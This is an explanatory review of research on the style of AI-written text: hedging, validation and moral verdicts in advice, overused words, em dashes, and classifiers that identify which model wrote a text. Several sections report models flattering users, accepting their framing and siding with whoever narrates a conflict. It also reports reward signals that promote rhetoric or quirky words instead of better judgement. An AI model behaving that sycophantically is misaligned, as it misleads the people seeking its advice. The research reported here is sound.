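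For each of the resulting 780 prompts, the model wrote eight answers and then acted as judge. It compared all 28 possible pairs twice, reversing the order the second time, and a choice that changed with the order counted as a tie. A relative of the Bradley–Terry formula, with room for ties, turned the results into scores:

P(A beats B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + ν · exp(s(B))), with ν greater than 1

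If ν is 2 and two answers have equal scores, each has a one-third chance of winning, and there is a one-third chance of a tie. An answer earned a positive signal if its score, after any deduction for being longer than the rest, was above the average of the other seven.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues compared the model's answers on its first and second passes through the dilemmas, using 101 features of wording, grammar and layout. On the second pass, the use of "must" and "should" rose by about one standard deviation, but only a quarter of that rise remained after the researchers adjusted for longer answers. "Because", "though" and "even if" became rarer, and words such as "thus" became more common. Sentences became shorter, and bullet points and bold type replaced headings and numbered lists. These changes were similar under all five theories. Kantian vocabulary even declined when the model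 argued as a Kantian, so the model had learned a way of delivering verdicts that it could use with any theory.

The reward favoured "must" and "should" more than any other feature. No program can check a moral verdict, so the judge had to rely on the text alone. Six of the 15 criteria in its instructions concerned rhetoric, including clarity, emotional appeal and whether the argument made its author credible. The eight answers also defended the same theory on the same dilemma, so style was probably one of the main differences between them. Any wording that tended to appear in winning answers became more likely, whether or not it had improved the argument.

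The judge that produced the new style was fairly sensible, however. Its overall choices followed its ratings for handling objections most closely (a correlation of 0.94), then logic (0.68), then rhetoric (0.53), so it was not simply choosing the most eloquent answer. On human-written arguments, it picked the one that people preferred in 78.5% of the pairs where it gave a consistent answer.

The researchers then tested the model on material it had not trained on:

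| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect replies to everyday advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Siding with whoever told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies accepting the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral, from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

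The model became more decisive and consistent, but its judgement did not improve and got slightly worse on the fables. The third measure counts how often the model sides with the narrator, whichever party is narrating. Such a model would tell the woman that her brother was stealing and tell the brother that he had earned the money, and training made it do so more firmly. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the easiest premise to obtain, the user's own account, but they have not tested that explanation.

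The small model scored its own replies for indirectness and framing. A larger model's scores changed in the same direction on both, but it rated 54.3% of the original replies as accepting the user's framing, compared with the small model's 5.2%, so the absolute figures mean little. The researchers trained one small model, once per set-up, and no people rated its arguments. Still, when they replaced the novels with invented dilemmas, most of the same features changed by nearly as much, which suggests that the reward produced the style.

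Tuning does not have to produce cautious advice. A reader who identifies machines by their hedging would probably fail to recognise this model, at least until they learned its style. Counting hedge words might not help either, because "can", "may" and "might" also became more common in the training answers. Even the untrained model gave indirect advice only 0.1% of the time when its prompt included four chosen examples, though it accepted the user's framing far more often.

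### Whether a warm tone earns trust

Developers might choose a warm voice because they expect people to trust it. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes how Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao tested this with 447 people in China. Participants first spent about six minutes discussing stress with a chatbot that was either supportive and used emojis or formal and efficient. Each participant then read a moral dilemma, with or without lives at stake, and saw the chatbot's scripted answer, which either accepted a smaller harm to prevent a larger one or refused to cause harm at all.

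Tone alone had little effect on how capable of moral feeling or moral choice a chatbot seemed; its effect depended on the stakes. When no lives were at risk, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. In life-or-death cases, they credited the formal one with more moral agency and feeling, particularly when it recommended the trade-off. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated, and each had one short conversation.

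In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked 758 people to imagine taking moral problems to an AI adviser. Those who found such systems likeable and intelligent also tended to see them as more moral. This seems to conflict with Zhang and Zhao's findings, but the survey did not vary the adviser's tone, and people who already think well of AI may simply rate it highly on everything. Zhang and Zhao's experiment is therefore the better evidence about tone, and it gives developers a reason to let an adviser's voice change with the seriousness of the problem.

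### The case for hedging and the case against it

The best reason to hedge is that the adviser often knows too little. It can't tell from the woman's message whether her mother agreed to pay the rent, and it hasn't heard the brother's side. An assistant also reaches far more people than a commenter on one forum thread, so giving everyone the same verdict on a contested question could shift what a whole society thinks. Liew and colleagues also cite scholars who want artificial advisers to encourage reflection instead of acting as moral authorities.

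However, a hedge can hide something the adviser knows. The mother may lose money every month that her daughter spends weighing both sides, and a show of balance can make a weak excuse look respectable. If every recommendation begins with "it might be worth", the reader also cannot tell which ones the adviser doubts.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* offers some support to each side. Making the model more direct did not improve its moral judgement, but the more cautious original already sided with the narrator 45% of the time, so caution had not prevented flattery. The sensible policy is to hedge in proportion to doubt. By that standard, a model can reasonably say "may" about the brother's motives, but probably not about whether the mother should know where her money goes.

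### A constant voice or an adaptable one

In a 2025 statement on flattery, OpenAI noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference". Someone in distress and someone who wants a quick second opinion need different replies, and an assistant that adapts can serve both. But if its voice stays constant, regular users learn what to expect and what to discount, and people who come across it elsewhere may recognise it.

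Adaptation makes the assistant's replies harder to recognize, even if most users change nothing. In the earlier example, 65% of the assistant's replies opened with a hedge, about three times the 20% rate for human advisers. If half the users switch to a blunt setting in which only 10% of replies open that way, the assistant's overall rate falls to 37.5%, less than twice the human rate.

Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to adapt its tone to the setting while its values and underlying personality stay the same. The stance of its advice may therefore stay the same even when the wording changes. If the woman asks for a blunt reply, Claude could drop the sympathy and the "might" but still consider her brother's side. But she would hope for the same fairness from a good human adviser, so it would be weak evidence that a machine wrote the reply.

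## Vocabulary, grammar and punctuation that distinguish models from people and from each other

Sympathy and balance particularly suit moral questions, but assistants' habits of grammar, vocabulary and punctuation appear in their writing on any subject. These habits account for much of what readers perceive as polish. Researchers have measured them mainly in essays, news, fiction and scientific abstracts, so their rates might differ in a reply to the woman about her brother.

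### Grammar

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from academic articles to television scripts. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage on 66 features of grammar and wording compiled by the linguist Douglas Biber. The models were GPT-4o, its smaller version GPT-4o Mini, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, each in a base and a tuned version.

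GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people did. One of its sentences contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It also used 2.1 times as many nominalizations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"), and it used passive verbs with no stated agent about half as often as people did. All the tuned models used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, while the base models were much closer to the human rate. These differences therefore come largely from training after the base stage, though the comparison can't show which part of that training causes them. Larger models didn't write more like people than smaller ones did.

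Reinhart and colleagues then used a classifier to identify the source of each passage from the 66 measurements. It labeled 9.8% of human passages as machine text and 4.2% of machine passages as human text. A machine passage was thus nearly ten times as likely as a human one to be labeled machine text. This is useful evidence, but the passages were 500 words long and came from genres on which the classifier had been trained. When the researchers tried similar classifiers on scientific abstracts by an older model, GPT-3.5, accuracy fell sharply, and classifiers trained on base Llama text did no better than guessing.

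Model text may be hard to detect in scientific writing because scientists already write dense, noun-heavy prose. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), linguistic features separated human from model text with an AUROC of only 0.65. If a model wrote noun-heavy prose in a forum reply, it would stand out more because forum replies are less formal. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays written with models had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote alone, and a third more adjectives. The difference in pronouns may not carry over to moral advice, since an adviser can hardly answer the woman without writing "you" and "your mother".

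*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* compares two generations of models with *New York Times* articles and finds that the newer, tuned models use less varied grammar, and especially less varied vocabulary, than the older, untuned ones. The newer models differ from the older ones in both generation and training, so either could be the cause.

### Overused words and phrases

In the same 500-word passages, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did and "tapestry" 155 times as often. The most overused word of the smaller base Llama model was "Deborah", mainly because one passage repeated the name 308 times. The words that the tuned models overused most appeared across many subjects, and "tapestry" was in 23% of GPT-4o's passages.

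A word like "tapestry" is strong evidence of authorship when it appears, but its absence is only weak evidence. If people and GPT-4o use the word about equally often in the texts that contain it, a GPT-4o passage is roughly 155 times as likely as a person's to contain it. But 77% of GPT-4o's passages lacked the word, so a person's passage is only about 1.3 times as likely to lack it. The word is also unlikely to come up in advice about a bank account.

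Ordinary phrases can also be signs of machine writing. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in a large collection of machine text and 870 in its collection of human text.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether human feedback could cause models to overuse certain words. They first had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model complete 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The base version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the tuned version used it 51.4 times. The rate for "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more often than the base version did, and 813 of them were also more common in its output than in the real abstracts.

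The researchers then had the tuned model write many versions of the same abstracts, and paired versions rich in overused words with versions of similar length that had few. They recruited raters in countries of the Global South, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workforce that technology companies often hire. After exclusions, 4,039 choices remained, and raters preferred the version rich in overused words in 52.4% of them.

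The result fits the idea that tuning amplifies slight preferences, but the evidence is fragile. Juzek and Ward's main test treats every choice as independent, although each rater made up to 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between raters and between pairs. Its figures imply a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is wide enough to include an even split.

The preference is also too small to explain the largest increases by itself. In the Bradley–Terry formula, 52.4% corresponds to a score gap of about 0.1. Even with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), that gap would multiply the odds of the favoured version by only about 2.6, but "nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent. When the word-rich version contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" does now. Raters who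 worked before these words became notorious might have chosen differently, or the model might have learned some of the words from its fine-tuning examples.

The overuse also appears in other languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists overused words for each language, including "align", "crucial" and "revolutionize" for English. Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, notes that a verb meaning roughly "emphasize" was on the lists for 24 of the 34. In Lee's own study of 398,296 Korean abstracts, a verb meaning "suggest" appeared in 21.4% of those from 2026, compared with 5.3% expected from the trend before 2023. These abstracts mix human and machine writing, so the figure reflects a change in published prose rather than how often a model uses the verb.

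Readers also look for sentences of the form "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted this pattern and variants such as "not X, but Y" in text from three sizes of Claude and in human writing. In speeches, the models used them 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the kind of writing closest to forum advice, the models used them 1.3 times per 10,000 words and people 8.2 times. On those figures, finding the pattern in a forum reply would suggest a human author.

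Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres. The software also counts ordinary uses of "not" and "but" as the pattern. Boggia checked an Italian version by hand and found that 82% of its hits in machine text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version had the same error rates, the gap in informal answers would almost disappear, while the gap in speeches would grow.

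### Em dashes, headings and lists

Freeburg asked twelve models for 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics in February and March 2026. In one version of the request, Freeburg told them to write plain paragraphs without headings, lists or bold type. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for seven of the models.

| Model | No instruction about layout | Told to write plain paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
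| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 em dashes per 1,000 words, but individual essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, and at least one exceeded GPT-4.1's average rate. Em dashes are much rarer on ordinary web pages. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*, which draws on 490,000 English web pages, reports a rate of about 0.58 per 1,000 words for January 2023. An em dash is therefore better evidence of machine writing in a casual forum reply than in a literary essay.

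Formatting was much easier to remove. Without the instruction, GPT-4.1 used 6.27 headings, list items and pieces of bold type per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6 used 0.96 and GPT-5.4 used none. With the instruction, eleven of the twelve models used none. Freeburg gives no human rate for these features, so the counts can only be used to compare models with each other.

The counts support Freeburg's explanation for the dashes much less. It extends the idea that models learn to structure their text from training documents full of headings and lists. Many of these documents use markdown, a simple code for layout in which dashes often mark boundaries. Freeburg argues that a model asked for plain prose drops the headings but keeps the em dash, because it is also ordinary punctuation.

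The main evidence that the habit begins in the training text is the base Llama model, which produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or about 0.5 per thousand. That rate is close to the web's in 2023 and far below that of the human essays. A model trained on web pages might reach it just by imitating them. Under this proposal, dashes should also persist when a model is asked for plain prose, but they almost vanished from the Claude and Gemini essays in the table.

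Freeburg acknowledges that the proposal is hard to disprove, since later training can explain either a high or a low rate of em dashes. A model trained on text with little markdown would provide a better test. Freeburg also discusses Sean Goedecke's rival explanation, which attributes the habit to digitised books from the nineteenth century, when em dashes were most popular.

### Telling one model from another

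Models often differ enough for software to identify which one wrote a text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 replies from each of five assistants: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They used 10,000 replies from each to train a classifier and the rest to test it.

The classifier predicts which assistant wrote a reply. A language model first converts the reply's text into a long list of numbers that summarises its wording and meaning. A final layer then turns those numbers into a score for each assistant, and the classifier picks the one with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier until the right assistant tends to score highest. On new replies, it was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

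Sun and colleagues then altered the replies to find out which information the classifier needed.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full reply | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Formatting only, with the words blanked out | 73.1% |
| A paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

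Word choice alone is usually enough to tell the models apart. A simpler classifier that used only single words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time. "Certainly" and "such as" pointed to ChatGPT, and "based on" and "according to" pointed to Claude. But the models can still be told apart after translation, which replaces every word, so they must also differ in what they choose to say and how they organise it. Sun and colleagues describe ChatGPT's replies as more detailed and Claude's as more concise.

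Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on each kind of altered text, so their high scores for paraphrases show that a paraphrase keeps enough information to identify the model. A classifier trained on original replies might do much worse on paraphrases. McGovern and colleagues tested a detector that used short sequences of letters, words and parts of speech, before and after a paraphrasing program called DIPPER reworded the texts. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of machine texts it catches with the share of the texts it flags that are machine-written, fell from 0.992 to 0.761.

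A classifier of this kind must also choose from a fixed list. When Sun and colleagues left Grok off the list and then tested Grok's replies, the classifier attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. It would also attribute the blunt forum commenter's reply to a model, because the list did not include people. McGovern and colleagues included human writers in one test, alongside ChatGPT and Claude. The F1 scores were 0.936 for ChatGPT, 0.920 for Claude and 0.877 for the human writers.

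Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Sun and colleagues' classifier distinguished four sizes of one tuned Qwen model with 59.8% accuracy, compared with 25% by guessing. Reinhart and colleagues' classifier also made most of its errors by confusing versions of the same model.

Supervised fine-tuning alone can pass one model's recognisable style on to another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of one base model, one on replies from Llama and the other on replies from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned two different base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A recognisable style is therefore poor evidence of preference tuning in particular.

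Asking a model for another style does not necessarily hide which model wrote the text. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026), six newer models wrote reviews imitating particular people. On a map that places similar texts close together, each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster, though some models varied their style more than others. Such maps can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so they are weaker evidence than a classifier's accuracy on new texts.

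### How marks go out of date

Freeburg counted 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1.43 in the later GPT-5.4, a drop of 87%. Freeburg takes the drop as a sign that OpenAI had identified the frequent em dashes and reduced them. The counts are consistent with that explanation but cannot show that the change was deliberate.

Because of this drop, an em dash points less strongly to GPT-5.4 than to GPT-4.1. If dashes follow the Poisson distribution used earlier for "upon", a 200-word reply from GPT-4.1 is about 8 times as likely to contain at least one as the same length of text from a typical early-2023 web page. A reply from GPT-5.4 is only about twice as likely. GPT-4.1 is also nearly twice as likely as the published essayists to use a dash in a passage of that length, but the essayists are nearly twice as likely as GPT-5.4 to use one. These ratios are rough because dashes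 often come in pairs and writers differ widely. Even so, a list of signs drawn up for GPT-4.1 could lead a reader to miss GPT-5.4 and suspect a person who likes dashes.

Volunteer editors at Wikipedia maintain one of the best-known lists of signs of AI writing. As of October 2026, their advice page names five signs as the most common in new machine text on Wikipedia, apart from a few unambiguous ones. The five include markdown, disclaimers about the availability of sources and vague claims of connection, but not em dashes or "delve". Several of them concern encyclopedia articles and would be of little use in judging advice. The editors also warn that human writing can contain the same signs, because models learned from text that people wrote.

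Vocabulary also changes over time. Lee describes earlier research in which "delve" became less frequent in English abstracts after people began discussing it as a sign of AI, while less well-known signs kept becoming more common. Either writers were deleting "delve" or newer models were using it less. In Lee's Korean abstracts, the typical words changed between 2025 and 2026. To test whether models could have caused this, Lee had five models write 1,437 abstracts. One model released in late 2024 tended to use the words that had peaked that year, which suggests that the typical vocabulary changes with each generation of models.

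Older signs of AI writing may remain common on the web even after a new model stops producing them, since people keep using other models and old pages stay online. In Pew Research Center's sample, em dashes rose from 8.58 per 10,000 words in July 2025 to 11.19 in January 2026, while a group of words associated with AI, including "delve" and "tapestry", fell from 28.15 to 26.02.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is the clearest account of a developer removing a habit from a model. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's replies, usually in metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in its replies as in others.

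OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing either word. The words also spread to replies without that personality, partly because OpenAI reused the model's own answers as fine-tuning examples. In March 2026 the company withdrew the personality, and mentions of goblins became rarer in GPT-5.4. It also removed the reward and filtered the training data.

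GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and its rate of mentioning goblins rose again. OpenAI gave Codex, its coding assistant, an instruction against mentioning such creatures and published a command that lets users remove the instruction. The same model can therefore show this verbal habit in some settings but not others.

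## Hedging, balance and validation in machine moral advice

Developers can remove em dashes or mentions of goblins from a model's prose between releases. The way an assistant treats the person asking may last longer, because raters and written guidelines both encourage it. It is also more central to moral advice, where an adviser has to decide how firmly to recommend something, how much to say for the other side and how much comfort to offer.

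### Measuring advice on a relationship forum

Van Nuenen took the 11,565 posts from r/relationship_advice, a Reddit community, between October 2025 and January 2026. The human advice was each post's highest-voted comment of at least 200 characters. The machine advice came from four models: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek v3.2. Each model received only the body of the post, without the title or any instructions, so its reply shows how it advises by default.

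To avoid having one language model judge another, van Nuenen mostly counted words and phrases from fixed lists.

| Measure | How it works | Top comments | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty ratio | "Definitely", "never" and similar words, as a share of these plus hedges such as "might" and "I think" | 0.42 | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Obligation ratio | "Should", "must" and "need to", as a share of these plus "might", "could", "would" and similar verbs | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.20 |
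| Leave ratio | "Leave", "break up" and "run", as a share of these plus "stay", "communicate" and "forgive" | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Therapeutic wording | "Boundaries", "healing" and "self-worth", per 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |
| Sentiment | How positive the wording is | 0.13 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| Action against validation | Permission to act ("you can leave") against affirmation ("you deserve better", "that sounds really hard") | 5:1 | about 1:4 |

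Even the forum's blunt commenters used roughly 1.4 hedges for every confident word, a certainty ratio of 0.42, although Van Nuenen describes the forum as slightly preferring confident wording. The models used between 2.6 and 5.7 hedges for every confident word, so the difference in hedging is one of degree. The difference in validation is much sharper, since the models used phrases such as "that sounds really hard" at over 100 times the forum's rate.

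Balance shows up in requests to "understand his perspective" or "consider her feelings". Top comments contained about 0.01 of these per 1,000 characters. Ministral used them 32 times as often, but that is still only about one per 3,000 characters, so many of its replies must have contained none.

The models also varied their tone less from subject to subject. When someone asked how to split the rent with a partner who earned more, the top comment proposed dividing it by income, 60 to 40, while a model wrote about honouring "your own boundaries around financial security". Across topics, the forum's use of therapeutic words varied about two and a half times as much as the models' did, relative to the average. So therapeutic language in a reply about rent is probably a better clue that a machine wrote it than in one about grief, where people use it too.

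### Where the forum was most certain

Van Nuenen picked out 153 posts in which at least 70% of the substantial comments used the language of leaving. These posts typically described abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. The leave ratio was 0.87 for the top comments and between 0.34 and 0.57 for the models. The gap between the top comments and the average of the four models was 0.41 on these posts, compared with 0.28 on all posts. Van Nuenen concludes that the models' caution reflects a limit on how directive they will be, not doubt about the case.

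Part of that widening arises because van Nuenen chose posts where people talked about leaving, which raises the human figure whatever the models do. The models' average leave ratio also rose in these clearer cases, from 0.30 to 0.46.

Another group of posts avoids this problem. It consists of the 891 posts that all four models gave labels implying harm when asked to classify them. In this group, the leave ratio was 0.64 for top comments and 0.39 for the models, and this gap of 0.25 is no wider than usual. The models were still much less likely than the forum to recommend leaving, even when they had identified harm. But the evidence that the gap grows with the clarity of the case is weaker than it appears from the 153 posts.

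### What the comparison leaves open

The choice of models also limits the comparison, as does the forum's taste for bluntness. The four models were cheap and mostly small, and the software identifier given for DeepSeek belongs to an older release than the one named. The models also differed greatly from one another. When asked about a boyfriend who expected his girlfriend to cook, clean and commute 70 miles to his flat, DeepSeek ended its reply with "RUN", while GPT-4.1-nano thanked the woman for her honesty and sorted the problem under seven numbered headings. A reader who expected machines to sound like GPT-4.1-nano would have taken DeepSeek's reply for a person's.

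AI assistants may have written some of the comments, since the posts date from late 2025 or later. That would bring the human figures closer to the AI figures, so the true gap might be larger than the measured one.

The design also can't show that preference tuning caused the gap, because it includes no base models. The models became blunter when told to write like a forum commenter, so their caution is a default, but supervised fine-tuning could have set that default just as well.

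### From an average difference to a single reply

The statistic *d* gives an estimate of how much human and machine replies overlap. It is the gap between their average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

Suppose a program scores replies for hedging. Human and machine scores both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with the same spread, and the machine average is *d* standard deviations higher. Take one random machine reply and one random human reply and subtract the human score from the machine score. Measured in standard deviations, the result has an average of *d*. Its own standard deviation is √2, because the variances of the two scores add up. The AUROC is the chance that this result is above zero:

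AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The same assumptions give the share of machine replies that a program would catch if it wrongly flagged 5% of human ones.

| *d* | AUROC | Machine replies caught at a 5% false positive rate | Likelihood ratio of a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 2.5 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 26% | 5 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 64% | 13 |

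In a check on 500 posts, van Nuenen reports differences larger than *d* = 0.5. With 11,565 replies on each side, a *d* of 0.5 would be nearly forty times its standard error, so chance could not explain it. But a program relying on a difference of that size would miss seven in eight machine replies.

In Van Nuenen's hand check, two coders compared 50 pairs of human and machine replies to the same posts. The human reply was more certain in 72% of pairs, and the machine reply was more therapeutic in 96%. Treated as AUROCs, these figures correspond to a *d* of about 0.8 for certainty and 2.5 for therapeutic framing. Both coders saw a clear difference in certainty in only 25 pairs, compared with 44 for therapeutic framing. The task would be harder for someone reading a single reply about a bank account, because the coders saw both replies side by side and the posts were about topics such as controlling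 behaviour and infidelity.

Combining marks improves detection, but less so when the marks are correlated. Two independent marks with a *d* of 1 each act like one mark with a *d* of √2, which raises the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.84. If the two marks have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the AUROC is only 0.79. Hedging and validation are probably correlated, since a gentle adviser is likely to use both.

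The formula is also only a rough guide when replies are short, because their scores don't follow a smooth bell curve. A comment that contains one "definitely" and no hedges has a certainty ratio of 1, and adding a single "might" cuts it to 0.5.

### Comparisons with other human advisers

In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a broader set of human answers. They collected 3,027 personal questions, with human replies, from earlier studies of advice, and gave the questions to eight models. They wanted to know whether models are too protective of "face", a sociologist's term for the self-image that people try to maintain in front of others. GPT-4o labelled each reply for several behaviours, and its labels matched the majority view of three human annotators more than 83% of the time.

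The rates for single replies translate directly into likelihood ratios:

| Behaviour | Models | People | Odds towards a machine if present | Odds towards a person if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 76% | 22% | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| Hedged or indirect language | 87% | 20% | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Suggesting only coping or reflection | 53% | 17% | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4.0 |

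A direct reply is therefore stronger evidence of a human author than an indirect reply is of a machine, provided nobody told the machine to be direct. GPT-4o used indirect language in 98% of its replies and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 55%, so indirect language is weaker evidence that Gemini wrote a reply than that GPT-4o did.

The last row gives some reason to doubt that assistants are balanced. Models ask users to consider the other person's feelings, but they also tend to accept the question as the user frames it. For example, one person who had fallen while longboarding asked how to become more fearless. A human adviser replied that fear was healthy, while GPT-4o offered strategies for becoming fearless.

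These human answers still don't represent the advisers most likely to sound like an AI assistant. Some of the data came from a study that compared ChatGPT with professional advice columnists, but Cheng and colleagues report only one pooled human rate. Neither they nor van Nuenen gives separate scores for counsellors or clergy. If counsellors offered validation in a hypothetical 70% of their written replies, the likelihood ratio for validation would fall from 3.5 to 1.1, and validation would be almost no evidence that a machine wrote the advice.

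*Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) compares human facilitators with a Llama model in the same role. The humans had a higher density of hedging and empathy words combined, but nearly all of theirs were hedges. Their turns contained 116 hedges and 3 expressions of empathy, while the model's contained 94 and 30. These counts are not adjusted for how much each side wrote, and running a meeting is not moral advice. Still, the results fit Mahapatra's finding that models hedge less than people in some kinds of writing, and they suggest that validation may carry over between settings better than hedging does.

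The nearest evidence on clergy concerns the content of advice. According to OSV News, researchers found that models rarely mention religion, and mention it less than people expect, when asked about practical matters such as grief, marriage, addiction or family conflict. A priest might offer the woman as much sympathy as an assistant, but would probably be more likely to mention prayer or the duty to honour one's parents. However, the absence of religion is little evidence that a machine wrote a reply, because most secular advisers leave it out too.

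### Newer models and consumer apps

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated some of these measurements on ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They used 1,000 posts from another Reddit community, "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the poster was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in all 1,000 cases. Klem and Peters sent each post through both the developers' programming interface, which most researchers use, and the ordinary chat website.

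On the websites, the four models offered validation in 89 to 96% of replies, so the habit has outlasted several generations of models. The rate of softened criticism varied far more:

| Model | Programming interface | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 75% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40% | 46% |

Someone who copies advice from a chat website is therefore more likely to post a softened reply than an automated account is if it uses the programming interface. Van Nuenen accessed all the models through such an interface, so they may have been blunter than the products most people use. Klem and Peters suggest that the websites' hidden instructions make the models warmer, but they can't confirm this with their study design.

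The absolute rates are less reliable than the differences. GPT-4o again did the labelling, and in a sample of 100 replies it found validation in 72%, while two human annotators found it in 63% and 58%. GPT-4o judged that 53% of the replies accepted the user's framing, compared with 31% and 36% for the annotators. The annotators also disagreed with each other about softened criticism in 26 of the 100 replies, despite having written definitions, which suggests that indirectness is an unreliable clue for ordinary readers.

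### Evidence about the cause

The earlier study of reward models by Bharadwaj and colleagues did not establish whether raters favour hedging and validation in advice. Cheng and colleagues examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three collections of preference data. The preferred replies contained significantly more validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones. Preference tuning can amplify slight preferences like these, so it probably contributes to both habits.

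The preference for validation can't fully explain the models' manner. Preferred and rejected replies did not differ significantly in how often they accepted the user's framing or suggested only coping and reflection. Models did both more often than people, so those habits may come from fine-tuning examples or the base model. Nobody in the study tested the cause directly by tuning a model on this data with and without the preference for validation.

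### Moral reasons that all sound alike

An assistant's manner also includes the kind of reasons it gives. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg divided moral reasoning into six stages. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at stages one and two, to other people's expectations and rules at stages three and four, and to rights and universal principles at stages five and six. On the woman's question, "taking her money is against the law" would be a stage-four reason, and "your mother has a right to decide what happens to her money" would be closer to stage five.

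Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, collected more than 600 answers from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, including Kohlberg's case of Heinz, who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife. Language models assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Stages five and six accounted for 86% of the answers, compared with about 20% in typical human samples. Only 10% of the answers were at stage four, where half of human reasoning falls. Asking a model to reason step by step or to answer as a moral philosopher made no significant difference.

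On those figures, an answer at stage five or six would favour machine authorship by about 4 to 1, and an answer at a lower stage would favour human authorship by nearly 6 to 1. These odds are unreliable because the human percentages are approximate norms from research on moral development, not scores for people who answered the same prompts. A judge trained to value talk of rights and dignity might also rate it generously, as Kasat and colleagues acknowledge. Advice columnists and ethicists, who argue about morality for a living, would probably score well above the typical adult.

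Kasat and colleagues also report that the models' stages hardly changed from one dilemma to another, with averages between 5.28 and 5.61. They describe the answers as "logically indistinguishable", which goes too far. Two answers can both appeal to rights and be scored at the same stage, but recommend opposite things.

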